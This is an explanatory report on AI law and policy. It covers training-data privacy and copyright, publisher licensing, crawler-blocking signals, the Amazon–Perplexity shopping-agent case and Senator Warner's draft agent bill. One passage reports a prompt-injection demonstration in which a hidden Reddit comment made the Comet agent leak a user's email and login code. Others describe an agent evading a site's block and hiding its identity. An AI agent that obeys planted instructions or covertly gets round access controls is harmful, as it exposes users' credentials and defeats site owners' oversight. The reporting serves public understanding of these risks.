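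The law is much stricter about sensitive data, such as information about health, religion or political opinions. A developer generally needs explicit consent or another narrow exception, for example that the person clearly made the information public. The novelist meets that exception if she mentions her own cancer in the acknowledgements. But any large collection of web pages will contain many posts like a stranger's description of a neighbour's illness on a forum, which the exception doesn't cover because the neighbour didn't make the information public.

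The "digital omnibus", a package of changes the Commission proposed in November 2025, would address both points. It would state in the GDPR that developers can rely on legitimate interests for AI if they give people an unconditional right to object. Since the board had already accepted this in principle, the change would mostly make developers' legal position more certain. The second change would go further, allowing a developer that had tried to avoid collecting sensitive data to keep what remained if removing it would take disproportionate effort, as long as the data did not appear in the model's answers.

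Developers can reasonably say that nobody can clean trillions of words perfectly. Privacy campaigners can answer that a right to object does little for the neighbour, who doesn't know the post exists. If the neighbour finds out after training, removing the post's influence may require the developer to retrain the model, and the proposal would excuse developers from that kind of effort. The European Parliament and the member states' governments must approve the changes.

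### Do strict laws send training abroad?

Copyright is territorial, so a developer can copy a book in Virginia under American law and sell the finished model in London. The Getty case shows that a developer can do this, at least when the model does not store the copied works, but it does not establish that Stability AI trained elsewhere because of British law.

The best measurements concern smaller decisions. In *Copyright's Impact on Data Mining in Academic Research* (2021), Christian Handke, Lucie Guibault and Joan-Josep Vallbé compared academic publications across countries and found that data mining made up a smaller share of research where researchers needed the rights holder's consent. In *Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production* (2024), Mert Demirer and colleagues found that two years after the GDPR took effect, European companies were storing about 26 per cent less data than comparable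 American ones and doing about 15 per cent less computing. Both studies suggest that strict laws reduce the use of data. Neither checked whether the work moved to another country, and neither covers the training of large AI models.

Biga argues that technology companies do move, and estimates that the EU's opt-out will preserve 942 billion euros of additional GDP by 2035 compared with an opt-in. Biga's estimate for an exception without restrictions is 1.2 trillion euros. These figures come from a model based on the assumption that an opt-in would substantially slow AI development, so they can't be evidence that it would.

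The location of the world's AI chips suggests that copyright is a secondary concern. Most of them are in the United States, despite the legal uncertainty there. Japan has offered developers much more certainty since 2019 without becoming a comparable centre. Chips, electricity and investors probably matter more. Narayan said nobody could build superintelligence in Britain because it lacks energy and data centres, as well as because of copyright.

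A legislature can reduce developers' incentive to train abroad by regulating the sale of a model instead of its training. India's proposed royalty would apply to revenue no matter where the developer trained its model, so a company could avoid it only by staying out of the Indian market. The AI Act's preamble says that developers who sell models in the EU must respect opt-outs regardless of where they trained. A preamble helps judges interpret a law but creates no duty by itself, and Szpunar's opinion separately considers whether EU copyright law can apply to training in other countries. If it can't, a publisher who opts out in Paris will have to rely on the Commission to enforce the AI Act against a developer in California.

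## Licensing deals and machine-readable refusals

Before courts and legislatures settle the law on training, publishers can sell an AI developer access to their work or try to keep out its crawlers, the programs that copy web pages automatically. Keeping crawlers out can help publishers sell access, because a developer has little reason to pay for pages it can take for free.

### Paying for training and paying for answers

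A developer may want an article for training or for display, which means fetching the article when a user asks a question and using it in the answer, often with a link. A model keeps what it learned in training after the contract expires, but a newspaper can keep charging for display because answering a question about last night's election requires last night's reporting.

Companies rarely disclose what they pay. Reddit's figures below come from its 2024 share prospectus. The other figures come from press reports, including *Condé Nast strikes AI licensing deal with Meta* (Davies, 2026) for Meta's contract with News Corp and *Who's suing AI and who's signing latest* (Tobitt, 2026) for OpenAI's in India.

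| Seller and buyer | Material | Price | Length | Use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News Corp and OpenAI (2024) | News | More than $250 million, partly in credits | 5 years | Training and display |
| News Corp and Meta (2026) | News | Up to $50 million a year | 3 years | Meta's AI products |
| New York Times and Amazon (2025) | News, recipes and sport | $20–25 million a year | Several years | Training and display |
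| Times of India's publisher and OpenAI (2026) | News | About $5 million a year | Undisclosed | Undisclosed |
| HarperCollins and Microsoft (2024) | Selected non-fiction books | $5,000 a title | 3 years | Training |
| Reddit and several companies (2024) | Forum posts | $203 million in total | 2–3 years | Access to old and new posts |

HarperCollins split the $5,000 evenly with the author, who could decline. That fee is a better guide than Anthropic's settlement to the price of permission to train on a book. But at $5,000 each, licensing the 482,460 books in that settlement for three years would cost about $2.4 billion. A developer would probably not pay that unless it expected to lose in court.

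Music companies have kept their prices secret. In late 2025 Universal settled its lawsuit against the music generator Udio, and Warner settled with Udio's rival Suno. Suno agreed to replace its existing models with ones trained on licensed music, which goes further than the Anthropic settlement.

Training seems to be a shrinking part of what news publishers sell, according to Rob Kelly, who has logged 99 AI licensing deals (The Media Copilot, *What 99 AI licensing deals reveal about the future of publishing*, 2026). *Anthropic Just Paid a News Publisher for the First Time* (Ehsan, 2026) reports that Anthropic, which had long relied on fair use, signed its first paid deal with a news publisher, the Associated Press, around the November midterm elections.

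Payment for display can be a flat fee or depend on use. The magazine group People Inc. describes its contract with Meta as an "all-you-can-eat flat access deal". ProRata, which builds AI search boxes for publishers' websites, instead passes on half of its advertising revenue, as the Reuters Institute explains. If an advert beside an answer earns 10 cents and one newspaper supplied 60 per cent of the answer, that newspaper gets 3 cents.

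### Telling a crawler to stay out

The oldest signal is robots.txt, a text file that a website publishes at a standard address. Web engineers agreed on the format informally in 1994. A publisher can use the line `User-agent: GPTBot` followed by `Disallow: /` to ask OpenAI to keep its training crawler off the whole site. OpenAI's search crawler and the program that fetches pages for ChatGPT users have different names, so a publisher can refuse training and still appear in ChatGPT's search results. This works only if the developer uses a separate crawler for each purpose. Google has long used one crawler for both ordinary search and the AI summaries above the results, and most publishers depend too heavily on Google to block that crawler.

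The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, set up a group to let sites refuse particular uses of their content rather than particular crawlers. The group's August draft, *A Vocabulary For Expressing AI Usage Preferences* (Keller and Thomson, 2026), defines two uses, training and search. A site that wants to allow only search would publish `train-ai=n, search=y`. If two statements conflict, the refusal takes precedence. If a site states no preference about a use, its preference counts as "unknown", and the developer decides what to do.

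The draft has no category for AI answers. Its definition of search excludes summaries, and its definition of training covers only changes to a model's weights. A publisher therefore couldn't use the draft to keep its work out of AI answers, a use that developers increasingly pay for. The group discussed a category for AI output in November 2025, but a meeting summary from the IETF (2025) describes the group as "back to square one" after a failed attempt to approve an earlier text. By March it had removed many of the disputed terms, according to minutes from the IETF (2026). The August draft still carries a notice that it doesn't reflect the group's consensus.

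Really Simple Licensing (RSL) lets a site state a price for its content as well as refuse its use. The pricing options include a subscription, a fee per crawl and a fee each time the content helps to generate an answer, according to Engadget's *Reddit, Yahoo, Medium and more are adopting a new licensing standard*. RSL also fills the gap in the IETF draft by allowing a publisher to let search engines list a page but not use it in AI answers. More than 1,500 organisations had endorsed RSL by December 2025, according to its backers' announcement, *RSL AI Licensing 1.0 Now an Official Industry Standard with New Capabilities* (RSL Technical Steering Committee, 2025). But a crawler can copy a page without first accepting the terms, so Crowell & Moring's *How Really Simple Licensing May Change Online Content Licensing* calls RSL largely a system of requests.

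Network companies such as Cloudflare can enforce a website's refusal because they deliver its pages. In July 2025 Cloudflare began blocking AI crawlers by default for new customers. It can also answer a crawler with code 402, "Payment Required". A Cloudflare executive told the RSL committee that Cloudflare's customers send over a billion of these responses a day. That figure counts requests for payment whether or not the crawler paid, and most of the crawlers may have left without paying.

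### One request, step by step

Suppose a local newspaper uses all these signals, and an AI developer's crawler wants its report on a school closure.

1. The crawler asks for robots.txt. It can skip this step, since it doesn't need the file to request the article.
2. It looks in the file for rules addressed to its name. A crawler that gives a false name, or is too new for the newspaper to have heard of, may find none.
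3. It requests the article. Cloudflare checks its name, internet address and behaviour, then delivers the page, refuses or demands payment. A crawler that imitates an ordinary browser and connects through household internet addresses may still get through.
4. The server sends the article, along with `train-ai=n` and a link to the RSL terms. The crawler can save the text and discard both.
5. The developer assembles its training data. Even if its own crawler obeyed every signal, it may find the same article on a site that copied it, or in an archive that collected it before the newspaper objected.

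Only Cloudflare's check in step 3 can stop a crawler whose operator is unwilling to comply. Keller and Thomson write, "Preferences are not a security mechanism."

Ignoring a signal can still have legal consequences, depending on the country. In the EU, the signal may count as a valid opt-out. In the United States, a federal judge in New York compared robots.txt to a "keep off the grass" sign in December 2025 and dismissed the publisher Ziff Davis's claim that OpenAI had illegally bypassed a technical barrier. Publishers who use stronger barriers may do better. Tobitt reports that another judge let Reddit pursue a claim that the AI search company Perplexity conspired to get around access controls. In September, more than 300 publishing executives went to Washington to ask for a law against unauthorised scraping, according to *Condé Nast, Hearst among 300 media execs to push federal ‘bad bots’*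 (Guaglione, 2026).

### How many sites refuse

On November 25, 2026, the little-known research site AnswerIndex checked the robots.txt files of the 10,000 most popular websites and could read 6,368 of them (*llms.txt Adoption & AI Crawler Blocking Index (Nov 25, 2026)*, 2026). Of the readable files, 16.8 per cent blocked GPTBot, OpenAI's training crawler, and 17.8 per cent blocked CCBot, the crawler of the free web archive Common Crawl. Only 6.7 per cent blocked OpenAI's search crawler. Site owners who refuse AI crawlers seem to object mainly to training.

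AnswerIndex had first reported 25.2 per cent for GPTBot because it counted 715 sites that blocked its access to robots.txt. Under the official standard, a crawler may treat such a site as having no restrictions, even if the owner has blocked access to everything on it.

Other counts are higher. *Four in 10 sites block AI bots with robots.txt*, published by Zyte, which sells scraping tools, reports that nearly 40 per cent of the world's top sites did so in September 2026. The results depend heavily on which sites and crawlers a researcher includes. Richard Fletcher of the Reuters Institute found that 48 per cent of the most-used news sites in ten countries blocked OpenAI's crawlers at the end of 2023. *AI Crawler Access for AEO and GEO* (2026) reviews further studies, one of which found that reputable news sites restrict AI crawlers far more often than misinformation sites do. If developers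 obeyed these restrictions, their training data would contain relatively more misinformation.

Few sites back up their rules with technical defences. The security company DataDome sent ten kinds of test bot to 21,491 websites, and 65.3 per cent of them let all ten through (Rijo, 2026, *Full bot protection drops to 2.4% of popular websites, DataDome finds*). DataDome sells protection against bots, so it has a reason to publicise this result.

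### How many crawlers comply

The best way to test whether crawlers obey robots.txt is to change the file and see whether their behaviour changes. *Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives* (2025) compared a permissive file with three stricter ones. The first stricter file asked bots to wait 30 seconds between pages, the second limited most of them to certain pages, and the third closed the whole site to most bots. On a scale where 1 means full compliance, AI assistants scored from 0.131 to 1.000 depending on the rule, so a single compliance rate can hide a lot of variation.

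Companies that monitor web traffic have more data but less control over the conditions. TollBit, which charges AI bots for access to publishers' sites, found that the share of AI bot requests bypassing robots.txt rose from 3.3 per cent in late 2024 to 13.26 per cent in the second quarter of 2025. By the end of that year it was about 30 per cent, according to TechRadar's *AI bot web traffic is closing in on human usage, experts warn*. Known Agents' *The Agentic Web Index*, based on more than 5,000 sites, reports that bots follow robots.txt 98.5 per cent of the time.

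Part of the gap comes from counting different bots. Known Agents includes search engines and marketing tools, and only 28 per cent of its bot traffic is related to AI. Even if AI bots committed every violation, though, their rate would be

1.5 ÷ 28 ≈ 5.4 per cent

assuming that both figures count visits in the same way. This is still far below TollBit's 30 per cent. TollBit's customers are mostly publishers, who probably forbid more and so give bots more rules to break.

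TollBit also counts every request to a forbidden page as a bypass, whatever the bot's operator has promised. PPC Land reports that in the first half of 2026, ChatGPT-User reached forbidden pages on nearly half of the European sites that had named it in robots.txt. ChatGPT-User fetches a page when someone asks for it, and there is a separate dispute over whether such a program should obey rules written for crawlers. These measurements provide little information about bots that pass as people.

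### Who can bargain

Individual contracts favour large publishers. Madhav Chinnappa, a former Google executive, told the Reuters Institute that OpenAI appears to sign one deal per country, usually with the largest publisher. A blogger can block GPTBot in two minutes, but OpenAI won't notice the loss and has no reason to offer a deal.

Licensing deals also favour rich developers. Ten contracts at 20 million dollars a year each come to 200 million dollars, which is 2 per cent of annual revenue for a developer that earns 10 billion and four times the annual revenue of a start-up that earns 50 million. An established developer may have copied much of the web before publishers began to object. OpenAI only announced how to block GPTBot in August 2023. A new rule in robots.txt therefore mostly restricts newcomers.

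When websites block crawlers, researchers lose access as a side effect. Many use Common Crawl because it is free, yet its crawler is the most widely blocked of the 14 in AnswerIndex's census. *Consent in Crisis* (2024), by Shayne Longpre and colleagues, found that robots.txt had closed off more than 28 per cent of the most actively maintained sources in C4, a public dataset built from Common Crawl, mostly within a year. A university can't replace those pages through a licensing deal with a publisher such as News Corp.

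### Collective licensing and competition law

If ten developers each negotiate with 3,000 publishers, they need 30,000 contracts. If the publishers join one organisation that sells access to all their work, 3,010 contracts are enough. The Internet Licensing Collective, formerly the RSL Collective, launched in November 2026 with more than 3,000 members, according to *The Internet Licensing Collective Pays Publisher For AI Usage* (Schwartz, 2026). Yahoo is its first customer, for an AI search engine called Scout. Unlike the scheme proposed in India, this one is voluntary for both publishers and developers.

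Yahoo pays an undisclosed fee that rises with revenue. Doug Leeds, the collective's co-founder, argues in Guaglione (2026), *Yahoo becomes first licensee of ‘Spotify-like’ collective AI content licensing model*, that this lets new companies in. He is right as long as the collective doesn't also demand a large minimum payment. Publishers' shares depend on how Yahoo uses their work. Deck (2026) notes in *Yahoo becomes first licensee of “Spotify-like” collective AI content licensing model* that an article that helps check a fact may earn less than one Yahoo displays and credits.

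The consultancy Mather Economics estimated that collective licensing could bring publishers 15 to 35 per cent of AI companies' revenue. At the low end, a developer that earns 10 billion dollars a year would pay 1.5 billion dollars a year, thirty times the most that Meta pays News Corp. But Media Operator, in *Collective Licensing Wants to Help Publishers Scrape Back Revenue From AI Companies*, judged that a planned British licence for AI training was unlikely to bring publishers transformational sums, and the money may disappoint small members.

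Competition law is another obstacle, because publishers who sell through one body at one price are competitors who have agreed on a price. The US Supreme Court ruled in 1979 that a similar arrangement, blanket licences for music, was not automatically illegal, partly because no single composer could offer instant access to millions of songs and partly because composers could still sell their own work separately. The RSL Collective's partnerships were also non-exclusive, according to Digiday's *Arena Group, BuzzFeed, USA Today Co, Vox Media join RSL’s AI content*.

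A joint refusal would be much riskier. In 1990 the Supreme Court held that lawyers in Washington had broken antitrust law by agreeing to turn down court-appointed cases until the city raised their fees. If publishers agreed to block a developer until it paid, they could face the same charge. Being much smaller than their customers is not generally a defence in American courts. Congress considered an exemption for news publishers but never passed it.

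Denmark's news industry shows the appeal and the limits of collective bargaining. Nearly all of it negotiates through one organisation, which has interim agreements with Google, Bing and other search engines. OpenAI has not signed an agreement, so no Danish news publisher has a contract with it, and the organisation sued the company in February 2026.

If a collective succeeds, somebody has to stop it from overcharging. The two largest American music collectives, ASCAP and BMI, have operated under antitrust settlements since 1941. Both collectives must offer a licence to anyone who asks, and a federal court sets the fee if the two sides can't agree. The Justice Department reviewed the settlements and left them in place in January 2021, after many businesses that play music said they depended on them.

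## Whether a website may shut out a user's AI agent

A crawler collects pages for an AI developer, whereas a shopping agent visits a website because a customer has asked it to buy something there. A shop that blocks the agent may lose the sale. Amazon nevertheless sued the AI company Perplexity over its shopping agent in November 2025, and in September 2026 it blocked Muse, a new agent from Meta.

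In August the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, ruled that Amazon probably can't use computer-hacking law against Perplexity. The ruling did not give agents a right to enter websites, but a draft bill by Senator Mark Warner would give them that right on the largest websites.

### How Perplexity's assistant shops

Perplexity's browser, Comet, runs on the user's own computer, much as Google Chrome does. It includes an optional agent called the Assistant. Take a shopper who has logged in to Amazon and asks the Assistant to buy a coffee grinder for less than 80 dollars. Rijo (2026), in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*, describes how the system works:

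1. Comet requests a page from Amazon's server and displays it, as any browser would.
2. The Assistant takes a screenshot and sends it from the shopper's computer to Perplexity's servers.
3. Perplexity's servers send back an instruction, such as to open the second search result.
4. The Assistant follows the instruction in the browser, which requests the next page from Amazon.

The cycle repeats until the Assistant has ordered a grinder. Perplexity's servers determine where to click, but every request to Amazon comes from the shopper's computer. The judges found the clearest account of this in *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation* (2026), which the digital-rights group filed jointly with Mozilla and others in support of Perplexity.

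Amazon objects partly to the secrecy. Browsers normally send each website a short line of text, the user-agent string, that identifies the program making the request. Perplexity chose not to use this line to signal that the Assistant was active, according to SCC Online's *AI assistant or user?* (2026). If it had, Amazon could have blocked the Assistant and still admitted people who were browsing with Comet themselves.

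### The March injunction

Amazon says it repeatedly told Perplexity to keep its agents out. It added a technical barrier on August 19, 2025, and alleges that within 24 hours Perplexity released a version of Comet that evaded it, as PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace* reports. Amazon sued on November 4. Perplexity answered that users' passwords stayed on their own computers and that Amazon cared more about showing people advertisements, according to Insurance Journal's *Amazon Sues Perplexity Over ‘Agentic’ Shopping Tool* (2025).

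Amazon's lawsuit relied on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986 and a similar California law. Under the federal provision that Amazon invoked, a company must show that the defendant intentionally accessed a computer without authorisation or beyond what was authorised, obtained information, and caused losses of at least 5,000 dollars within a year.

On March 9, 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney granted a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that applies until the court decides the case. She found "strong evidence" that Perplexity had broken both laws, and ordered it to keep its agents out of Amazon's systems and destroy the data they had obtained (Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026)). Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026) explains that under her ruling, a customer's permission could not replace Amazon's.

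Chesney based this on a 2016 Ninth Circuit decision against Power Ventures, a company that kept using people's Facebook accounts, with their consent, after Facebook told it to stop. The court gave the example of a man who borrows the key to a friend's safe deposit box and takes a shotgun to the bank. The bank may throw him out even if his friend has given him permission to open the box.

The appeals court paused Chesney's order on March 17, the day it was due to take effect, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026).

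### Why the Ninth Circuit disagreed

At the June hearing, the judges looked for the right analogy, and Judge Eric Tung suggested that the user might be handing Perplexity a key, which Perplexity then used to enter Amazon's computers. Judge John Hinderaker remarked that the 1986 law was "not really built" for AI, according to a news report on Stockopedia.

Their decision of August 4, written by Judge Milan Smith, depends on the meaning of "access". The Supreme Court held in 2021 that accessing a computer means entering it or a particular part of it. The statute punishes "whoever" does this without authorisation, and the Ninth Circuit took "whoever" to mean a person. It wrote that the Assistant "is a tool, not a person for statutory purposes", as quoted by McCarthy (2026) in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*. So either the shopper or Perplexity had to be entering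 Amazon's servers. The court chose the shopper, because receiving screenshots and sending back instructions, as Perplexity did, does not by itself amount to entering. It therefore did not need to decide whether Amazon could overrule its customers' permission.

Neither side had a precedent that fitted. The 2016 decision dealt mostly with authorisation and only a little with access. Perplexity could cite a case in which a browser extension only collected data Facebook had already sent to the user, but the Assistant does more than collect data passively.

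The judges also applied the rule of lenity, under which courts read an ambiguous criminal statute in the defendant's favour. Violations of the law can lead to prison. The judges worried that Amazon's interpretation would expose ordinary shoppers to prosecution for helping Perplexity gain access, and they doubted that Congress had intended this.

The court's reasoning is less convincing on the California law, which also covers someone who causes a computer "to be accessed". The court said the user was still the one causing the access, but a company whose servers choose every click could reasonably count as a cause too.

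Amazon also had little evidence of harm. It argued that the Assistant made shopping worse, but the judges thought that customers who had chosen to use the Assistant would blame it rather than Amazon. They found the evidence of security risks limited, and wrote that an injunction would reduce consumer choice and hold back a new technology. On August 18, Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to rehear the case (FindLaw, 2026). In its petition, Amazon called the tool "uniquely reckless" (Law360, *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*). The court refused on September 10 (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026).

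### What Amazon can still do

The ruling addresses only how likely Amazon is to win its claims under two hacking laws, based on the evidence so far. Those claims continue in the district court, where Amazon could still offer better evidence. The appeals court did not consider a separate fraud provision of the federal law because Amazon had not pressed it on appeal (ComplexDiscovery's *Ninth Circuit Vacates Amazon Injunction*).

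Amazon can also rely on contracts. The judges wrote in a footnote that it could still regulate access through its terms of service. A customer who uses the Assistant against those terms may be breaking a contract. Amazon could close the customer's account, but suing the customer would recover little money and attract bad publicity. To win against Perplexity, Amazon would need to show that Perplexity had accepted the terms itself or had wrongly encouraged customers to break them. Eric Goldman, a law professor whose blog published McCarthy's analysis, points out that Ticketmaster won on several legal theories in 2007 against a company whose software helped brokers buy up event tickets. He suggests Amazon might likewise win on other grounds.

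Courts may treat agents that run in the cloud differently. At its launch in 2025, OpenAI's ChatGPT agent used a browser on OpenAI's servers, so OpenAI's computers contacted the website. A shopper would notice little difference, but a court could more easily find that OpenAI had accessed Amazon's systems. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) warns that such designs carry more legal risk. Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) advises agent makers to avoid direct connections between their servers and other companies' sites. If they follow this advice, a narrow ruling about one browser could influence agent design for years.

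The same distinction could hurt Perplexity. On September 21 Amazon filed an amended complaint accusing the company of misleading the Ninth Circuit about what its servers do (Constantin, 2026, in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*). If Amazon can prove that those servers connect directly to its store, the ruling will lose its main factual basis.

The decision does not stop Amazon from blocking agents by technical means. Amazon began blocking Muse on the evening of September 20, after Meta declined to remove Amazon from the service. Bishop (2026) reports in *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping* that Amazon cited security, privacy and transparency. Amazon told shoppers that "an unauthorized AI agent" violated conditions they had agreed to. It also said that Muse did not identify itself and appeared to store customers' login details.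 Meta had said at the launch that Muse could use passwords and payment details from secure storage without seeing them.

So Amazon is allowed to try to keep agents out, but a company in Perplexity's position probably does not commit a hacking offence by getting around the barrier. This favours whichever company has better engineers and puts small websites at a disadvantage, because they have few engineers.

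### The AI AGENT Act

Warner, a Democrat from Virginia, released the *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (Warner, 2026) in June as a discussion draft, which senators often use to get comments on a proposal. He had not yet introduced it. The bill number and committee were blank, and one deadline was still in brackets. Bills that haven't passed lapse when the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, so Warner will almost certainly have to introduce the proposal in the next one.

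The draft covers an online service if it had more than 50 million US customers or subscribers in at least one month of the past year. Shops, social networks, financial services and AI products can all qualify. Amazon's store clearly does, and ChatGPT probably does too, so an AI company might have to admit rival agents to its own service. A service below the threshold, such as a retailer with 40 million customers, could still refuse all AI agents.

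Users of a covered platform could appoint a "custodial user agent" to manage their purchases, posts and account settings. The platform would have to maintain an interface for these agents on "fair, reasonable, and nondiscriminatory terms", and could not give its own agent a better connection than it gives competing agents. An agent would get no more access than its user has. The FCC adopted a similar principle in *Carterfone*, that customers may attach their own equipment if it does no harm.

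Platforms could charge for heavy use. An agent that checks a price every minute for a week sends 10,080 requests, while a person might check twice. But the fee would have to be proportionate to the cost, complexity and risk of providing access. Lost advertising income isn't one of those factors, and Amazon earned more than 50 billion dollars from advertising in 2024.

A platform could turn an agent away on any of these grounds:

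- The company offering the agent has not registered with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency.
- The agent has repeatedly facilitated fraud or other malicious activity.
- The customer has withdrawn consent.
- The agent fails the platform's published security and privacy standards.

The security ground gives platforms the most discretion. A platform would write its own standards, though they would have to be reasonably necessary to address a threat and consistent with industry practice. It could block an agent immediately, but would have to explain why to the agent's provider and the FTC and allow time, provisionally 14 days, to fix the problem. The provider could appeal to the FTC, which could restore access if it found the block arbitrary or unsupported. The draft sets no deadline for the FTC's decision, so a start-up could be blocked for the whole Christmas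 season even if it later won its appeal.

In return for access, agents would owe their users a loyalty close to what a lawyer owes a client. An agent could not benefit itself at the user's expense, cause harm it could reasonably foresee, or depart from the user's instructions. It would have to act with the care of a prudent person, keep records of its actions, and get specific permission before handing its authority to another company's agent. It could not sell customers' data or use it for advertising. No contract or consent form could waive these duties.

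Every agent provider would have to register with the FTC before using the new interfaces. The FTC could accept a provider's own statement that it complies, and would have 180 days to evaluate the registration or delegate the evaluation to an approved certification body. It could revoke the registration of a provider that broke the rules. The *AI AGENT Act Section-by-Section* from Senator Warner's office says registration would guard against malicious apps like "This Is Your Digital Life", the personality quiz that the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica used to collect data from Facebook.

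The FTC would count each affected user as a separate violation when setting fines. It can already seek more than $50,000 per violation of this kind of rule. The maximum fine for a platform that wrongly blocked an agent with 10,000 users would therefore exceed $500 million, although a real penalty would probably be much lower.

### One purchase under the ruling and the bill

The table returns to the shopper who wants a coffee grinder. It assumes that the Assistant's provider has registered under Warner's draft.

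| Question | Under the August ruling | Under Warner's draft |
|---|---|---|
| May Amazon block the Assistant? | Yes, if it can detect it | Only on the listed grounds |
| May Amazon's terms ban all shopping agents? | Yes | No, not registered ones |
| Must the Assistant identify itself? | Hacking law probably does not require it | Yes, because Amazon must be able to verify the shopper's authorisation |
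| Does it matter if the agent runs in the cloud? | Yes, it may change who "accesses" Amazon | No |
| Does a small shop get the same answer? | Yes | No, it may refuse any agent |
| May the Assistant favour a grinder that earns it a commission? | The court did not consider this | Not at the shopper's expense |

The draft would require Amazon to admit the Assistant, but only if Perplexity stopped disguising it. To qualify for access as a custodial user agent, the Assistant would have to act transparently.

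The Ninth Circuit also treated the Assistant as the shopper's tool, while Warner would make it a representative with duties of its own. If the Assistant buys a 79-dollar grinder that earns the Assistant's maker a 5 per cent commission, rather than an equally good 65-dollar one that earns no commission, the maker gains 3.95 dollars and the shopper loses 14. Warner's draft would forbid this, but his office says commissions could still be acceptable if the agent put the shopper's interests first. Neither approach settles who pays if the Assistant orders ten grinders by mistake.

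### Security, choice and certification

Platforms say they need control over agents to protect their customers. In its letter of October 31, 2025, Amazon (2025) complained that Perplexity's terms gave it broad rights to collect passwords, payment methods and shopping histories while disclaiming responsibility for security. Outsiders can also hijack a legitimate agent. In August 2025 researchers at the browser company Brave showed that instructions hidden in a Reddit comment could make Comet reveal a user's email address and a one-time login code. A shop that can't recognise agents will struggle to tell a hijacked agent from a customer. This is a good reason to make agents identify themselves, but a weaker reason to exclude agents that do.

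Amazon also has a commercial motive. A shopper who never sees the page doesn't see the sponsored results, so Perplexity's accusation about advertising is plausible. Amazon's own "Buy For Me" tool buys goods from other companies' websites. In January 2026 some small retailers complained that Amazon had listed their products this way without asking.

According to Constantin, an Amazon spokesperson told Bloomberg that agents should respect a business's decision about whether to take part, and compared them with food delivery apps and online travel agencies. The food comparison helps Amazon, because California has required delivery apps since 2021 to get a restaurant's agreement before taking orders for it. But restaurants needed that law because they had little power over the apps, whereas Amazon can block an agent by itself. The travel comparison helps Amazon less. The airline Ryanair won a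 US jury verdict against Booking.com in 2024 under the same hacking law, but the judge overturned it because Ryanair had not proved $5,000 in losses.

Agent makers answer that people may choose how to use their own accounts. Perplexity compared its Assistant to Apple's Safari browser filling in an address at checkout. Amazon replied that the Assistant does much more, which seems right, since Safari doesn't choose what to buy. The stronger argument is that a person could lawfully ask a friend to sit at the keyboard and do the same shopping.

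The Knight First Amendment Institute and the American Civil Liberties Union told the court that journalists and researchers use automated tools to study online platforms, and that many rely on volunteers who share access to their accounts. The groups worried that a platform could block investigations of itself if its objection were enough to support a hacking claim. The News/Media Alliance (2026), which represents publishers, took the opposite side and filed a brief supporting Amazon. Its members already have trouble keeping crawlers out, and an agent that fetches articles through a subscriber's browser would be even harder to stop.

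Goldman sees no easy solution. Websites need to be able to turn away hostile traffic, but they tend to claim more control than they need. If every site could set its own enforceable rules for software, ordinary people might break the law without knowing it. Companies could still negotiate access. Bishop (2026), in *Amazon’s fight with Meta*, says it is unclear whether the big platforms will agree on rules for agents or how payments will work.

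Warner's answer depends on the FTC and its certifiers being able to tell which agents are safe. That is hard, because the same agent can behave differently on two identical requests, and its maker may replace the underlying model every few months. Imagine an agent that makes a serious error in one purchase out of 10,000. A certifier who ran 1,000 test purchases would have about a 90 per cent chance of seeing no errors at all, yet at a million purchases a day the agent would make about 100. To be 95 per cent confident that the rate was below one in 10,000, the certifier would need roughly

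3 ÷ 0.0001 = 30,000

test purchases without a single error, and would have to repeat them after each major update. Even then, the tests would cover only the tricks that the certifier had thought of.

The draft's rules on who does the testing are also fairly loose. A certification body may not get most of its revenue from any single agent maker or platform, but it could get all of it from three agent makers in equal shares. Self-attestation is weaker still, because a malicious developer would attest falsely.

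A registry would be more useful after something had gone wrong, because the FTC would know whom to investigate and could withdraw the provider's access everywhere at once. But if the provider had 20 million users, all of them would lose their agent on the same day, including those it had served well. The FTC might hesitate to do that, and removing a provider from the registry would become harder as the provider grew.

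## Who is responsible for what an agent does

The Ninth Circuit treated Perplexity's Assistant as a tool, which cannot be sued. If an agent orders ten coffee grinders instead of one, or gives thousands of customers wrong information, a person or a company has to bear the loss. Britain is a useful test of whether existing law can determine who is responsible, because its regulators and a group of senior lawyers took positions on this in 2026.

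Existing British law usually lets people who buy goods online cancel within 14 days of delivery for any reason, so a shopper whose agent ordered ten grinders instead of one can return nine for the price of the postage. This right doesn't cover hotel rooms or train tickets, so an agent's mistake in booking one could cost its user the full price.

### What British regulators expect

The DRCF's *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (2026) explains how existing law applies to personal AI agents, which act for consumers. The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the data protection regulator (ICO) and the communications regulator (Ofcom) issued this joint statement on October 30. In a letter of November 16, the DRCF (2026) told the Chancellor and three other ministers what the regulators expect of companies that bring such agents to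 market.

The regulators hold companies responsible for their agents, however autonomously the agents act. The ICO's director of technology regulation said on October 8 that autonomy "is not an excuse for poor compliance" (Neely, 2026, *AI agents*). But the ICO acknowledged that the way developers train large models makes it technically hard to comply with data protection law. It has asked for evidence to help it write guidance and a statutory code on agents.

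The most practical advice is in the CMA's *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (March 2026). A business is responsible for an agent's actions in the same way as for an employee's, even if another company designed or supplied the agent. It should tell customers that they are dealing with AI if this might affect their decisions. It should also test the agent before using it, have someone with suitable experience review its work regularly, and fix problems quickly. A business that breaks consumer law can be fined up to 10 per cent of its worldwide turnover and may have to compensate customers.

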